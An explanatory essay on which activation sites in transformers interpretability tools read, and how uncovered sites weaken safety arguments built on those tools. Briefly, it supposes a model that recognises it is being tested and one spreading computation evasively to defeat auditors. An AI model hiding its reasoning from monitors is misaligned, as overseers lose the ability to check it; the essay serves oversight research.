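# Which parts of a language model interpretability tools read, and what the unread parts mean for safety arguments

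## The parts of a transformer and what it means to instrument one

Interpretability research examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to find out how the network produces its outputs. A large language model computes many millions of these numbers, called activations, for even a short prompt, and each interpretability tool decodes only some of them. One tool might decode a single vector per token halfway through the model. Another might replace some of the model's components and use the behaviour of the rest without explaining it. Anyone who uses such a tool as evidence that a model is safe has to know which activations it covers and in what sense.

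A site is a named place in the forward pass, such as the output of a particular layer, where a researcher can record activations. The forward pass is the single run from input tokens to output probabilities. A site is instrumented if a tool records and decodes the activations there.

### One token through the model

The models discussed here are mostly decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token from the tokens before it. One example is Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a vector width of 4,096, 32 attention heads per layer and 14,336 hidden units in each multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds a head width of 128 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

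*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". If Llama receives the same prompt, we can follow the last token, the second "Aunt", through the model.

The model first looks up the row for "Aunt" in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers per vocabulary item. That row is the starting value of this position's residual stream, a vector the model keeps for each token position. Every attention and MLP layer adds its output to that vector.

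In each of the 32 layers, the model then makes a rescaled copy of the stream (normalization) and passes it to attention, which also receives the copies from all earlier positions. The model adds the attention output to the stream, normalizes again, passes the result through the MLP, and adds the MLP output to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time, so attention is the only part of the layer that moves information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". After layer 32, the model normalizes the stream once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, a sampling rule picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the end of the text.

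With vectors as rows, the whole pass is:

$$x_i^{0} = W_E(t_i)$$

$$m_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{head}^{l,h}\big(N(x_1^{l-1}),\dots,N(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\big(N(m_i^{l})\big)$$

$$p_i = \mathrm{softmax}\big(N(x_i^{L})\,W_U\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, $W_E(t_i)$ its row in the embedding matrix, $x_i^{l}$ the residual stream after layer $l$, and $m_i^{l}$ the stream in the middle of the layer, between attention and MLP. $H$ is the number of heads, $L$ the number of layers and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. $N$ is normalization, and each place where it occurs has its own learned weights $\gamma$. Llama uses the variant RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square:

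$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

where $d$ is the width of the vector, $\varepsilon$ a small constant and $\odot$ multiplication entry by entry.

The MLP widens its input to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result back to 4,096. Llama's MLP uses a gate, $\mathrm{MLP}(z) = \big(\mathrm{SiLU}(zW_{\text{gate}}) \odot zW_{\text{up}}\big)W_{\text{down}}$, where SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately.

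This arrangement is called pre-norm because normalization comes before each sublayer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that early transformers normalized at the output of each block and that modern ones consistently normalize beforehand, but its layer equations leave out $N$ for simplicity. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the residual stream view of transformers, does the same. Anyone who copies a list of sites from either set of equations will miss the normalization steps.

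Every sublayer adds its output to the stream, so the stream's final value in Llama is the sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Any component can therefore read what any earlier one wrote. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this to represent the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one can contribute to another.

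Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, but as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains, the stream is not a linear function of its own earlier values. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream after layer 10, the stream after layer 20 does not simply change by $v$, because the layers in between receive a different input and their outputs change nonlinearly. A description of the stream at one layer therefore cannot be carried over to a later layer by addition alone.

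### Inside an attention head

An attention head does two jobs, and the formulas separate them. Write $\bar{x}_i$ for the normalized stream that enters the layer at position $i$. The head computes a weight for each earlier position $j$ and the current one:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{\bar{x}_i\,W_{QK}\,\bar{x}_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

and then uses the weights to add up vectors from those positions:

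$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\,\bar{x}_j\,W_{OV}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_V W_O$$

The product $\bar{x}_i W_Q$ is the query of the current position, $\bar{x}_j W_K$ is the key of position $j$, and $\bar{x}_j W_V$ is its value. The attention score, the number inside the softmax, is large where query and key match. The weights $a_{i,j}$ for all pairs of positions make up the attention pattern. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, the QK circuit determines this pattern and the OV circuit determines what information the head moves. (They write vectors as columns, so their products run in the opposite order.) With a head width $d_h$ of 128, both $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ have rank at most 128 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so each head reads from and writes to only a small part of the stream.

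Two features of Llama complicate the formulas a little. It rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before multiplying them, so $W_{QK}$ in effect varies with the distance between the two tokens. Its 32 heads also share 8 sets of keys and values, with four heads to a set.

The split between the QK and OV circuits affects what a model predicts. Elhage and colleagues examined one-layer models without MLPs and found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". These heads also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK circuit matches "keep" with "in" or "at", the OV circuit uses "keep" to promote "mind" and "bay", and neither circuit depends on all three words. The split also allows frozen attention, a shortcut that much later work relies on, in which the analyst treats the attention pattern on a given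 prompt as a constant.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on labelled activations from one site. It uses the activations at that site to predict a label, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true, and does not decode any other information there.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads one site and predicts the same site. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, plus an error:

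$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad x = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} + \text{error}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training favours a small reconstruction error and few active features. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features on the 4,096-dimensional vectors of Llama-3.1-8B.

A transcoder has the same form but predicts a different site from the one it reads: it takes the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs to minimize

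$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $\lambda$ sets the price of active features. The exact reading point matters for a list of sites. The transcoders for the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, have 163,840 features each and read the MLP input after normalization.

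Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the prediction for layer $l$ as $\hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l' \le l} f^{l'} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}$. Because each pair of layers $l' \le l$ has its own decoder matrix, a 32-layer model needs 528 of them, while separate transcoders need 32.

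A crosscoder reads several layers at once and predicts those same layers from one shared set of features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, along with "causal" variants whose features may not use a later layer to predict an earlier one. The layers covered vary from one crosscoder to another. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's public set of tools for the Gemma 3 models, which includes both crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). According to Google's model card, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the crosscoders use four layers of the residual stream, while the CLTs predict the MLP outputs of the whole model.

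### Reading, replacing and explaining

Calling a site "covered" can mean that a tool reads its content, replaces the computation that produces that content, or explains why the computation took the form it did. These claims differ in strength.

SAEs and probes read a model's activations. An SAE on an MLP's output can show that a feature for Polish surnames is active, but not how the MLP computed it. A researcher can use gradients to measure how much an earlier feature influences this one, but the result holds only for that prompt because the MLP between them is nonlinear.

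Dunefsky and colleagues test a transcoder by putting it in the MLP's place and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises. If the substitute is good enough, the direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another in a later layer, at the same position, is the earlier feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The researchers used a similar product with the embedding matrix to find, without running any text, that one feature in the first MLP of GPT-2 small responds most to the tokens "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

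The gain does not seem to make features harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from an SAE on the MLP's input. With samples this small, a difference of three is weak evidence about which is better, but the result does suggest that transcoder features are not much less interpretable.

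However, replacing an MLP is not the same as explaining it, since an exact copy would replace it perfectly and teach us nothing. A good transcoder helps explain the MLP because its parts are few and readable, but it covers only the MLP. If the MLP's input contains "Sally" because an attention head copied it from eight tokens back, the transcoder does not show why the head copied it.

A single attention head is enough to show reading without explanation. Let the head sit at the second "Aunt" in the prompt above, and suppose that it puts a weight of 0.9 on "Sally" and 0.1 on "sad", with the rest negligible. Its output is

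$$0.9\,\bar{x}_{\text{Sally}}W_{OV} + 0.1\,\bar{x}_{\text{sad}}W_{OV}$$

An SAE on this output might correctly report a strong "Sally" feature. The softmax gives those weights only if the scaled score of "Sally" exceeds that of "sad" by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. One head could produce that gap because its query matches the names of aunts. Another head with the same OV circuit could produce it because its query matches any person's first name, and "Sally" is the only one in the prompt. Both heads would then output the same vector, so even a better SAE would return the same features for both. Recording the attention pattern as well would show where each head attended, but not why. Safety reviewers worry about cases like this because the heads would produce different outputs on another prompt, for example one that mentions a friend called Tom between "Sally" and the second "Aunt".

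Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem. An earlier analysis of the prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku had produced an attribution graph, a diagram of how features contribute to an output on one prompt, with a strong edge from the "Sally" features to the output "Sally". This meant, in effect, that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which they did not consider a useful explanation. They broke the attention scores down into pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side, and found that the relevant heads combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the key side of those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names, which is good evidence that the feature was part of the reason the model had produced "Sally".

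### Counting the sites of a 32-layer model

The table counts the sites that the equations define in Llama-3.1-8B, with all heads in a layer grouped together and queries and keys recorded after rotation. The last column marks what a single SAE reads when trained on the residual stream after layer 16.

| Part of the model | Sites | Number | Sites the SAE reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | stream entering layer 1 | 1 | 0 |
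| Normalization before attention | denominator, normalized vector | 64 | 0 |
| Attention heads | queries, keys, values, scores, pattern, weighted sum of values | 192 | 0 |
| Attention output | vector that attention adds to the stream | 32 | 0 |
| Middle of the layer | stream between attention and MLP | 32 | 0 |
| Normalization before the MLP | denominator, normalized vector | 64 | 0 |
| Inside the MLP | gate input, up-projection, gated activations | 96 | 0 |
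| MLP output | vector that the MLP adds to the stream | 32 | 0 |
| End of the layer | stream after the layer | 32 | 1 |
| Final normalization | denominator, normalized vector | 2 | 0 |
| Output | logits, probabilities | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 549 | 1 |

The total depends on how finely the model is divided into sites. He and colleagues offer four training positions per layer (the stream after the layer, the attention output, the MLP output and the transcoder), which makes 128 for the same model. Counting every head separately, along with the shared keys and values, gives 4,965. The SAE reads one site however they are counted, so the fraction of sites read is a poor measure of coverage, and a reviewer learns more from seeing which rows have a zero.

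One site can still hold a lot of information. The stream after layer 16 is the sum of 33 vectors: the embedding, 16 attention outputs and 16 MLP outputs. The SAE reads only this sum, so it cannot identify what each component contributed, and it does not read the attention patterns that shaped the sum. Of the remaining sites, 276 come later in the pass, and the model computes their activations from the stream after layer 16 at this and earlier positions. The bottleneck argument starts from this fact and claims that reading the residual stream is enough because all influence on the output passes through it.

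More SAEs of the same kind would increase the count in only one row. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of seven Qwen models, including Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers like Llama. The same placement in Llama would raise the count in the end-of-layer row from 1 to 32.

A list of sites made for one model may be wrong for another. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that attention and MLP run in parallel from the same input in the Pythia models, so there is no site in the stream between them. The names of recording points can also be misleading. *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, part of the documentation for the widely used recording library TransformerLens, describes "attn.hook_out" as the residual stream after attention. From the name, a reader would expect the vector that attention adds, which is a different row of the table.

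### Why a gap in the list becomes a gap in the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its top claim rests on narrower claims, and each of those rests on evidence or on an assumption that the author has to state and defend.

Suppose a developer claims that a model does not recognize during a set of tests that it is being tested, on the evidence that no feature for "this is a test" became active in the SAE after layer 16. The claim depends on at least two further premises. The SAE's dictionary must contain such a feature if the model has one, and the recognition, if it occurs, must be present in the residual stream after layer 16 in a form that the SAE decodes. The second premise can fail in ordinary ways. The model might form the recognition in layer 20 from information that does not suggest a test at layer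 16, or a head in layer 25 might attend differently in tests because of a query-key match that no single feature expresses.

If the site list marks the later layers and attention scores as untouched, a reviewer can see that the developer needs to account for them. The developer might then extend the tools, run an experiment to show that those sites don't matter for the behaviour in question, or limit the claim to layer 16. If the list omits those sites, the safety argument still depends on the assumption that they don't matter, but nobody has stated that assumption or has to defend it.

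## Listing which sites existing tools read

A coverage table shows which parts of a model a set of tools reaches. It has a row for each site and a column for each tool. Each cell is marked *read*, *replaced* or *explained*, in the senses given above, or *untouched* if the tool does none of these. The cell should also give the layers and data used to train the tool, because a dictionary trained on web text at layer 12 is weak evidence about chat transcripts at layer 30.

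For open models, a reviewer can fill in most of the table from the technical reports that accompany public dictionaries. Most of the work is matching the names in each report to sites, and the names vary between reports.

### Filling in one column

For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained SAEs on the lab's Gemma 2 models at three sites in each layer, which they call the attention head outputs, the MLP outputs and the post-MLP residual stream. The last of these is the stream after the layer. They recorded the MLP output after the extra normalization step that Gemma 2 applies to each sublayer's output, so it is the vector that the MLP adds to the stream.

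For the attention site, Lieberum and colleagues recorded the outputs of the heads before the matrix $W_O$ and concatenated them into one vector. Each head fills its own stretch of this vector, which has the advantage that a researcher can see from a feature's decoder vector which heads it draws on. A matrix multiplication and a normalization step separate the vector from what attention adds to the stream. In the list of sites for Llama, this SAE therefore belongs under the weighted sum of values inside the attention heads rather than under "attention output".

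The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42, and both have SAEs at all three sites in every layer. The 2B model also has a set of transcoders for its MLPs. The 27B model has 46 layers, but its SAEs read only the residual stream, at layers 10, 22 and 34. The instruction-tuned 9B model also has SAEs only on the residual stream, at layers 9, 20 and 31. Lieberum and colleagues number layers from zero, so layer 10 is the eleventh.

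The dictionaries range from about 16,000 to about a million features, but the million-feature SAEs exist only for the residual stream at three layers of the 2B and 9B models. For the base models, the researchers trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text similar to the pretraining data of the earlier Gemma 1 models.

Lieberum and colleagues' table of releases adds up to 431 SAEs at 210 sites, since many sites have SAEs of two or more sizes. They report over 2,000 SAEs in total because they also released versions that differ in how many features are active at once. Counting each released SAE as a separate site would overstate the coverage about tenfold.

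### The other public suites

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the same three sites and covered every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They also trained transcoders for every MLP, which read the residual stream just after the normalization step that precedes the MLP. The all-layer dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features. Four layers of each model (16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model) also have residual-stream SAEs with a million features, and a crosscoder covers the same four layers. Each transcoder comes in two versions, one with a skip connection, which is a dense linear map from the MLP's input to its predicted output. The part of the prediction that passes through this map has no features to inspect.

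Every Gemma 3 model has a second set of dictionaries for its instruction-tuned version. McDougall and colleagues made these by continuing to train the first set on chats, with user prompts from two public datasets and responses from the Gemma models.

The documentation of Gemma Scope 2 is inconsistent about which models have cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). McDougall and colleagues list them only for the 270M and 1B models, but Google's model card for the instruction-tuned 4B dictionaries describes a folder of CLTs. The card's text may be a template shared by all the models. A reviewer can resolve such a conflict only by checking the files.

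Llama Scope (He et al.), from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, has 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper describes all of them as SAEs, although 64 are transcoders. There are two dictionary sizes at each of 128 training positions, and those positions make up just under a quarter of the 549 sites counted earlier.

Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models with 24 to 64 layers, and its SAEs read only the residual stream. The release has 14 groups of SAEs, two per model, with a total of 544 SAEs at 272 sites, all in the same row of the coverage table. Each SAE has about 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which either 50 or 100 are active at a time. Six of the models are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned. Alibaba Cloud reports training the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data, an eighth of the smallest amount that Lieberum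 and colleagues used.

Two of the Qwen-Scope models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses a few small MLPs, called experts, for each token. One of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, has 256 experts in each layer and uses 8 at a time, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). The router's scores are a site that Llama does not have, and an SAE on the residual stream does not read them.

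The open-source library circuit-tracer, which builds attribution graphs, comes with a different kind of suite. The library needs a transcoder for each MLP in the model. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) lists per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B (taken from Gemma Scope), Llama 3.2 1B and the dense Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, along with CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and a 1B Llama model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the Qwen3 transcoders all have the same number of features, regardless of model size.

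Llama Scope 2, despite its name, covers Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. According to *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a page on the public dictionary platform Neuronpedia, OpenMOSS combined transcoders with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention) modules, which stand in for attention much as transcoders stand in for MLPs. The graphs also show which pairs of features cause a Lorsa feature to attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia's entry for the attention module at layer 13 lists about 16,000 features, with 64 active at a time. *Llamascopium*, the documentation for OpenMOSS's training library, dates this combination, which the team calls a complete replacement model, to February 2026.

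The largest Llama model with a public dictionary on Neuronpedia's November 2026 list is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, for which the company Goodfire released an SAE. The list gives the SAE's name and maker but not its layer or site. A reviewer with only an entry like this should write "not stated" in the cell. The entry does not support writing "untouched", which would mean that the tool does not read the site, or guessing from what other groups usually do.

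| Suite | Models | Sites read or components replaced | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | weighted sum of values, MLP output, stream after the layer | all | 16k to 1M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | stream after the layer | 3 of 46 | 131k |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M to 27B | weighted sum of values, MLP output, stream after the layer; MLPs replaced | all | 16k and 256k; more at 4 layers |
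| Gemma Scope 2, CLTs | Gemma 3 270M, 1B | MLPs replaced | all | 256k and 512k |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | attention output, MLP output, stream after the layer; MLPs replaced | all 32 | 32k and 128k |
| Llama Scope 2 | Qwen3-1.7B | attention and MLPs replaced | complete model | 16k for attention at layer 13 |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | stream after the layer | all | 32k to 128k |
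| circuit-tracer, per-layer | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | MLPs replaced | all | 164k for Qwen3 |
| circuit-tracer, CLTs | Gemma 2 2B, a 1B Llama | MLPs replaced | all | 2.5M in one Gemma set |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | not stated in the catalogue | not stated | not stated |

### Anthropic's published decompositions

Anthropic's 2024 SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet read the residual stream at a single middle layer. Lieberum and colleagues observed that research on more modern models normally used residual-stream SAEs at one layer, and gave this as a reason for building a suite that covered every layer.

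In 2025 Anthropic published a method that replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Ameisen and colleagues developed it on an 18-layer model, and Anthropic then used it for ten investigations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on topics such as multi-step reasoning, planning and hallucination. The method's attribution graphs took attention patterns as given until Kamath and colleagues added a way to explain them, which they used on the Aunt Sally prompt.

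A reviewer can't use either of these decompositions to fill in a column for a newer Claude model, because the developer may have used the same kind of tool at another layer, or a different tool. The entries must come from documents about that model, such as its system card, in which the developer describes the model's capabilities and safety tests. For each interpretability result in a system card, the reviewer should record the tool, site, layer and training data that the developer names, and write "not stated" for anything missing. That includes the site if the developer writes only "we examined the model's internal representations".

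### The coverage table

The next table compares seven of these tools, mostly on the largest model where a suite's main tools cover every layer. It shows only sites inside a layer, so it omits the token embeddings and logits that attribution graphs use as end points.

| Site in each layer | Gemma Scope, 9B | Gemma Scope 2, 27B | Llama Scope, 8B | Llama Scope 2, 1.7B | Qwen-Scope, 27B | circuit-tracer, Qwen3-14B | Anthropic's CLT, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
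|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, scores, pattern | untouched | untouched | untouched | replaced, explained | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Weighted sum of values | read | read | untouched | replaced | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Attention output | untouched | untouched | read | replaced | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| MLP input | untouched | partly read | partly read | partly read | untouched | partly read | partly read |
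| Inside the MLP | untouched | replaced | replaced | replaced | untouched | replaced | replaced |
| MLP output | read | read, replaced | read, replaced | replaced | untouched | replaced | replaced |
| Stream after the layer | read | read | read | untouched | read | untouched | untouched |
| Normalization denominators | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched | untouched |

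A transcoder only partly reads the MLP's input. Its encoder takes in the whole vector, but training rewards it only for predicting the MLP's output. If the residual stream contains information that the MLP ignores and a later attention head uses, training doesn't push the transcoder to learn a feature for it. An SAE at the same site would have to reconstruct that information too.

Six of the seven tools read or replace the MLP output, more than cover any other site. Four read the stream after the layer, and four cover the result of attention, either before or after $W_O$. Only Llama Scope 2 covers the scores and patterns that determine where attention goes. The entry for Claude 3.5 Haiku in that row would change to "explained" for prompts that researchers had analysed with Kamath and colleagues' method. No tool in the table decodes the normalization denominators, and circuit-tracer holds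 them and the attention patterns fixed while it computes a graph.

### How coverage changes with model size

Coverage decreases as models grow. In Gemma Scope, SAEs read 78 sites in the 2B model and 126 in the 9B model, but only 3 in the 27B model. A year later, Gemma Scope 2 covered every layer of a 27B model with SAEs and transcoders, though its CLTs stop at 1B. Across the suites here, the largest public model with both attention and MLPs replaced has 1.7 billion parameters, the largest with a CLT has about 2 billion, and the largest with a transcoder for every MLP has 27 billion. Qwen-Scope's residual stream SAEs cover models of up to 35 billion parameters.

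Storage and computing requirements explain much of this. To store the activations for all three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 17 pebibytes of disk space, and the whole suite took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. A CLT is harder to scale because its parameters grow with the square of the number of layers, as McDougall and colleagues found. A 64-layer model such as Qwen3.5-27B would need 2,080 decoder matrices, about four times the 528 that a 32-layer model needs.

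These limits are practical. In a joint review of circuit tracing by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku was a frontier model when Anthropic built its CLT. A developer with enough computing power can evidently go well beyond the public suites, so the public record doesn't reliably show what a developer could have done privately.

Coverage can also thin because a tool has fewer features per dimension in larger models, which a table of sites does not show. The circuit-tracer transcoders have 163,840 features for every model size, but the streams they read widen from 2,048 dimensions in Qwen3-1.7B to 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, so the number of features per dimension falls from 80 to 32. Qwen-Scope keeps about 16 features per dimension across its dense models of all sizes.

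Nobody knows how much an SAE with a smaller ratio misses. McDougall and colleagues write that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and they list the size of this loss and its practical importance as an open problem. Larger models probably represent more concepts, so a dictionary of fixed size is likely to leave out more of them. A reviewer who marks a site as "read" should at least record the dictionary size beside it.

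### Ways to overstate coverage

The phrase "all layers" causes the most confusion, because each layer contains many sites and the phrase doesn't specify which ones a tool reads. Qwen-Scope covers all layers of its models but only one row of the table. The circuit-tracer transcoders cover every MLP but no attention heads.

The problem is worse where a model has components that the reviewer's list leaves out. The Qwen3.5 models mix ordinary softmax attention with linear attention, which uses less compute by keeping a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing the current token with each of them. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) studied how Qwen3.5 and similar hybrid models look up an entry in a prompt. The intact models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, but removing one particular block of linear-attention layers eliminated the ability in every model. Qwen-Scope's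 SAEs read the stream after these layers, so they may well show the result of the lookup, but they do not read the running summary. A table copied from Llama would have no row for that summary.

It can also be unclear from a name which model a dictionary belongs to. Hanna and colleagues list transcoders for "Llama-3.2 (1B)" and CLTs for "Llama-3 (1B)", while the joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues refers to "Llama-3.1-1B". These are probably the same model, but a coverage table should identify the exact weights. It should also separate base models from their instruction-tuned versions. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results at Google DeepMind in which most features carried over between the two, which gives some support for using a base model's dictionary on a chat model. They still trained a second set of dictionaries for chat, and anyone who relies on a base dictionary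 should measure its reconstruction error on the chat model.

The entry "replaced" needs its own measurement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* separates reconstruction, how closely a transcoder's output matches the MLP's, from replacement, how closely the whole modified model's predictions match the original's. A reader would expect "replaced" to mean the second, but the paper classes the widely used "replacement score" of attribution graphs as a measure of reconstruction. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that extra training brought their replacement models' predictions closer to the original's without improving the replacement score.

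A released dictionary adds coverage only where someone runs it. Qwen-Scope includes an SAE for every layer, but when the Qwen team used it to compare benchmarks, they took features from the SAE at one chosen layer, and only at the last token of each question. A developer who did the same in a safety evaluation could correctly list only that layer and token position as "read".

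## Checking whether everything must pass through the residual stream

Qwen-Scope's SAEs read only the residual stream, and so do Gemma Scope's on its largest model. There is a good reason for this choice. Since every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, whatever the early layers pass on to the late ones should be there to read. To show that such a tool is enough, however, a developer needs three premises:

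1. All influence of the prompt on the output crosses the residual stream.
2. The tool decodes what is there.
3. The researchers understand what the tool decodes.

If all three hold, nothing that affects the output escapes the researchers. This is the bottleneck argument.

Published work usually states the first premise alone. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, a forum post, places each of its SAEs at a "bottleneck that all prior information in that forward pass routes through". *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the stream as a vector that "encodes everything the model has computed about the current token" up to that layer. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which trains SAEs only on the residual stream, more carefully calls it "the main thoroughfare for information flow". None of these texts goes on to claim that nothing relevant escapes.

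### Proving the first premise

A cut is a set of activations through which every path from input to output must pass. For a standard transformer, the stream vectors after any layer $l$ form a cut, provided that we take them at all positions. Write

$$X^{l} = (x_1^{l}, \dots, x_n^{l})$$

for a text of $n$ tokens. In layer $l+1$, attention at position $i$ uses only $x_1^{l}, \dots, x_i^{l}$. The model adds the result to $x_i^{l}$, which gives $m_i^{l+1}$, and the MLP uses only $m_i^{l+1}$. The weights are constants, and the rotation of queries and keys depends only on the position number. There is therefore a fixed function $F_{l+1}$ with

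$$X^{l+1} = F_{l+1}(X^{l})$$

and if we apply the remaining layers in turn, we get

$$p_n = \mathrm{softmax}\big(N(x_n^{L})\,W_U\big) = G_l(X^{l})$$

for a fixed function $G_l$. Two texts with the same $X^{l}$ must get the same next-token probabilities, however much their activations differed before layer $l$. Nothing in the earlier layers has another route to the output.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives essentially this proof and reports a test of it. The researchers ran the prompts "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?" through SmolLM2-135M, a small open model. They then replaced the second prompt's stream with the first's at one layer and let the model continue. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same output probabilities as for the Australia prompt.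 The same happened at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They note that the match is exact because the same weights process the continuation. The experiment therefore mainly checks that the software has no side channel, and the support for the claim comes mainly from the proof.

The proof assumes a single stream, so it does not cover designs such as the one in *Attention Residuals*, where a layer can weight each earlier layer's output separately.

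### Why one position is not enough

The stream at the last position determines the output by itself only after the final layer, because until then heads in later layers can still read the other positions. Suppose the head that copies "Sally" in the Aunt Sally prompt is in layer 20. After layer 16, the name may be missing from the vector at the second "Aunt" and present only at the position of "Sally". An SAE run only at the second "Aunt" could then reconstruct the vector there perfectly and never show the name.

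The prompts about Australia and France both end in a question mark, so their last positions have the same vector before the first layer. If Qasim and colleagues had replaced only that vector, the model would still have answered the question about France.

In a long text, the last position is a small part of the cut. For a 2,000-token transcript, Llama's stream after one layer consists of about 8.2 million numbers, of which the last position holds 4,096, or 0.05%.

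Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. They then edited its activations to change what it represented about one tile. They thought editing a single layer was unlikely to work, because later layers would take in information about the unedited board from earlier positions in the move sequence. They therefore edited the activations at the last position in a chosen layer and in every layer after it.

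Language models can also store intermediate results at other token positions. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) studied computation across filler tokens, which carry no content of their own, placed between a question and its answer. On tasks where the model had to look up two values and add them, the residual stream held the first value at early filler positions, the second at later ones, and the sum in late layers just before the answer. A monitor that reads only the answer position could miss the separate values.

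*Reading Between the Dots* gives some reason for optimism about reading the stream at all positions. A method that needs little compute recovered most of the hidden values without labelled examples. It combined a language model as judge with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer to see which tokens it favours. However, these tasks split cleanly into steps, and the paper leaves open whether an auditor could still decode a model that had learned to spread its computation evasively.

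### What the cache changes during generation

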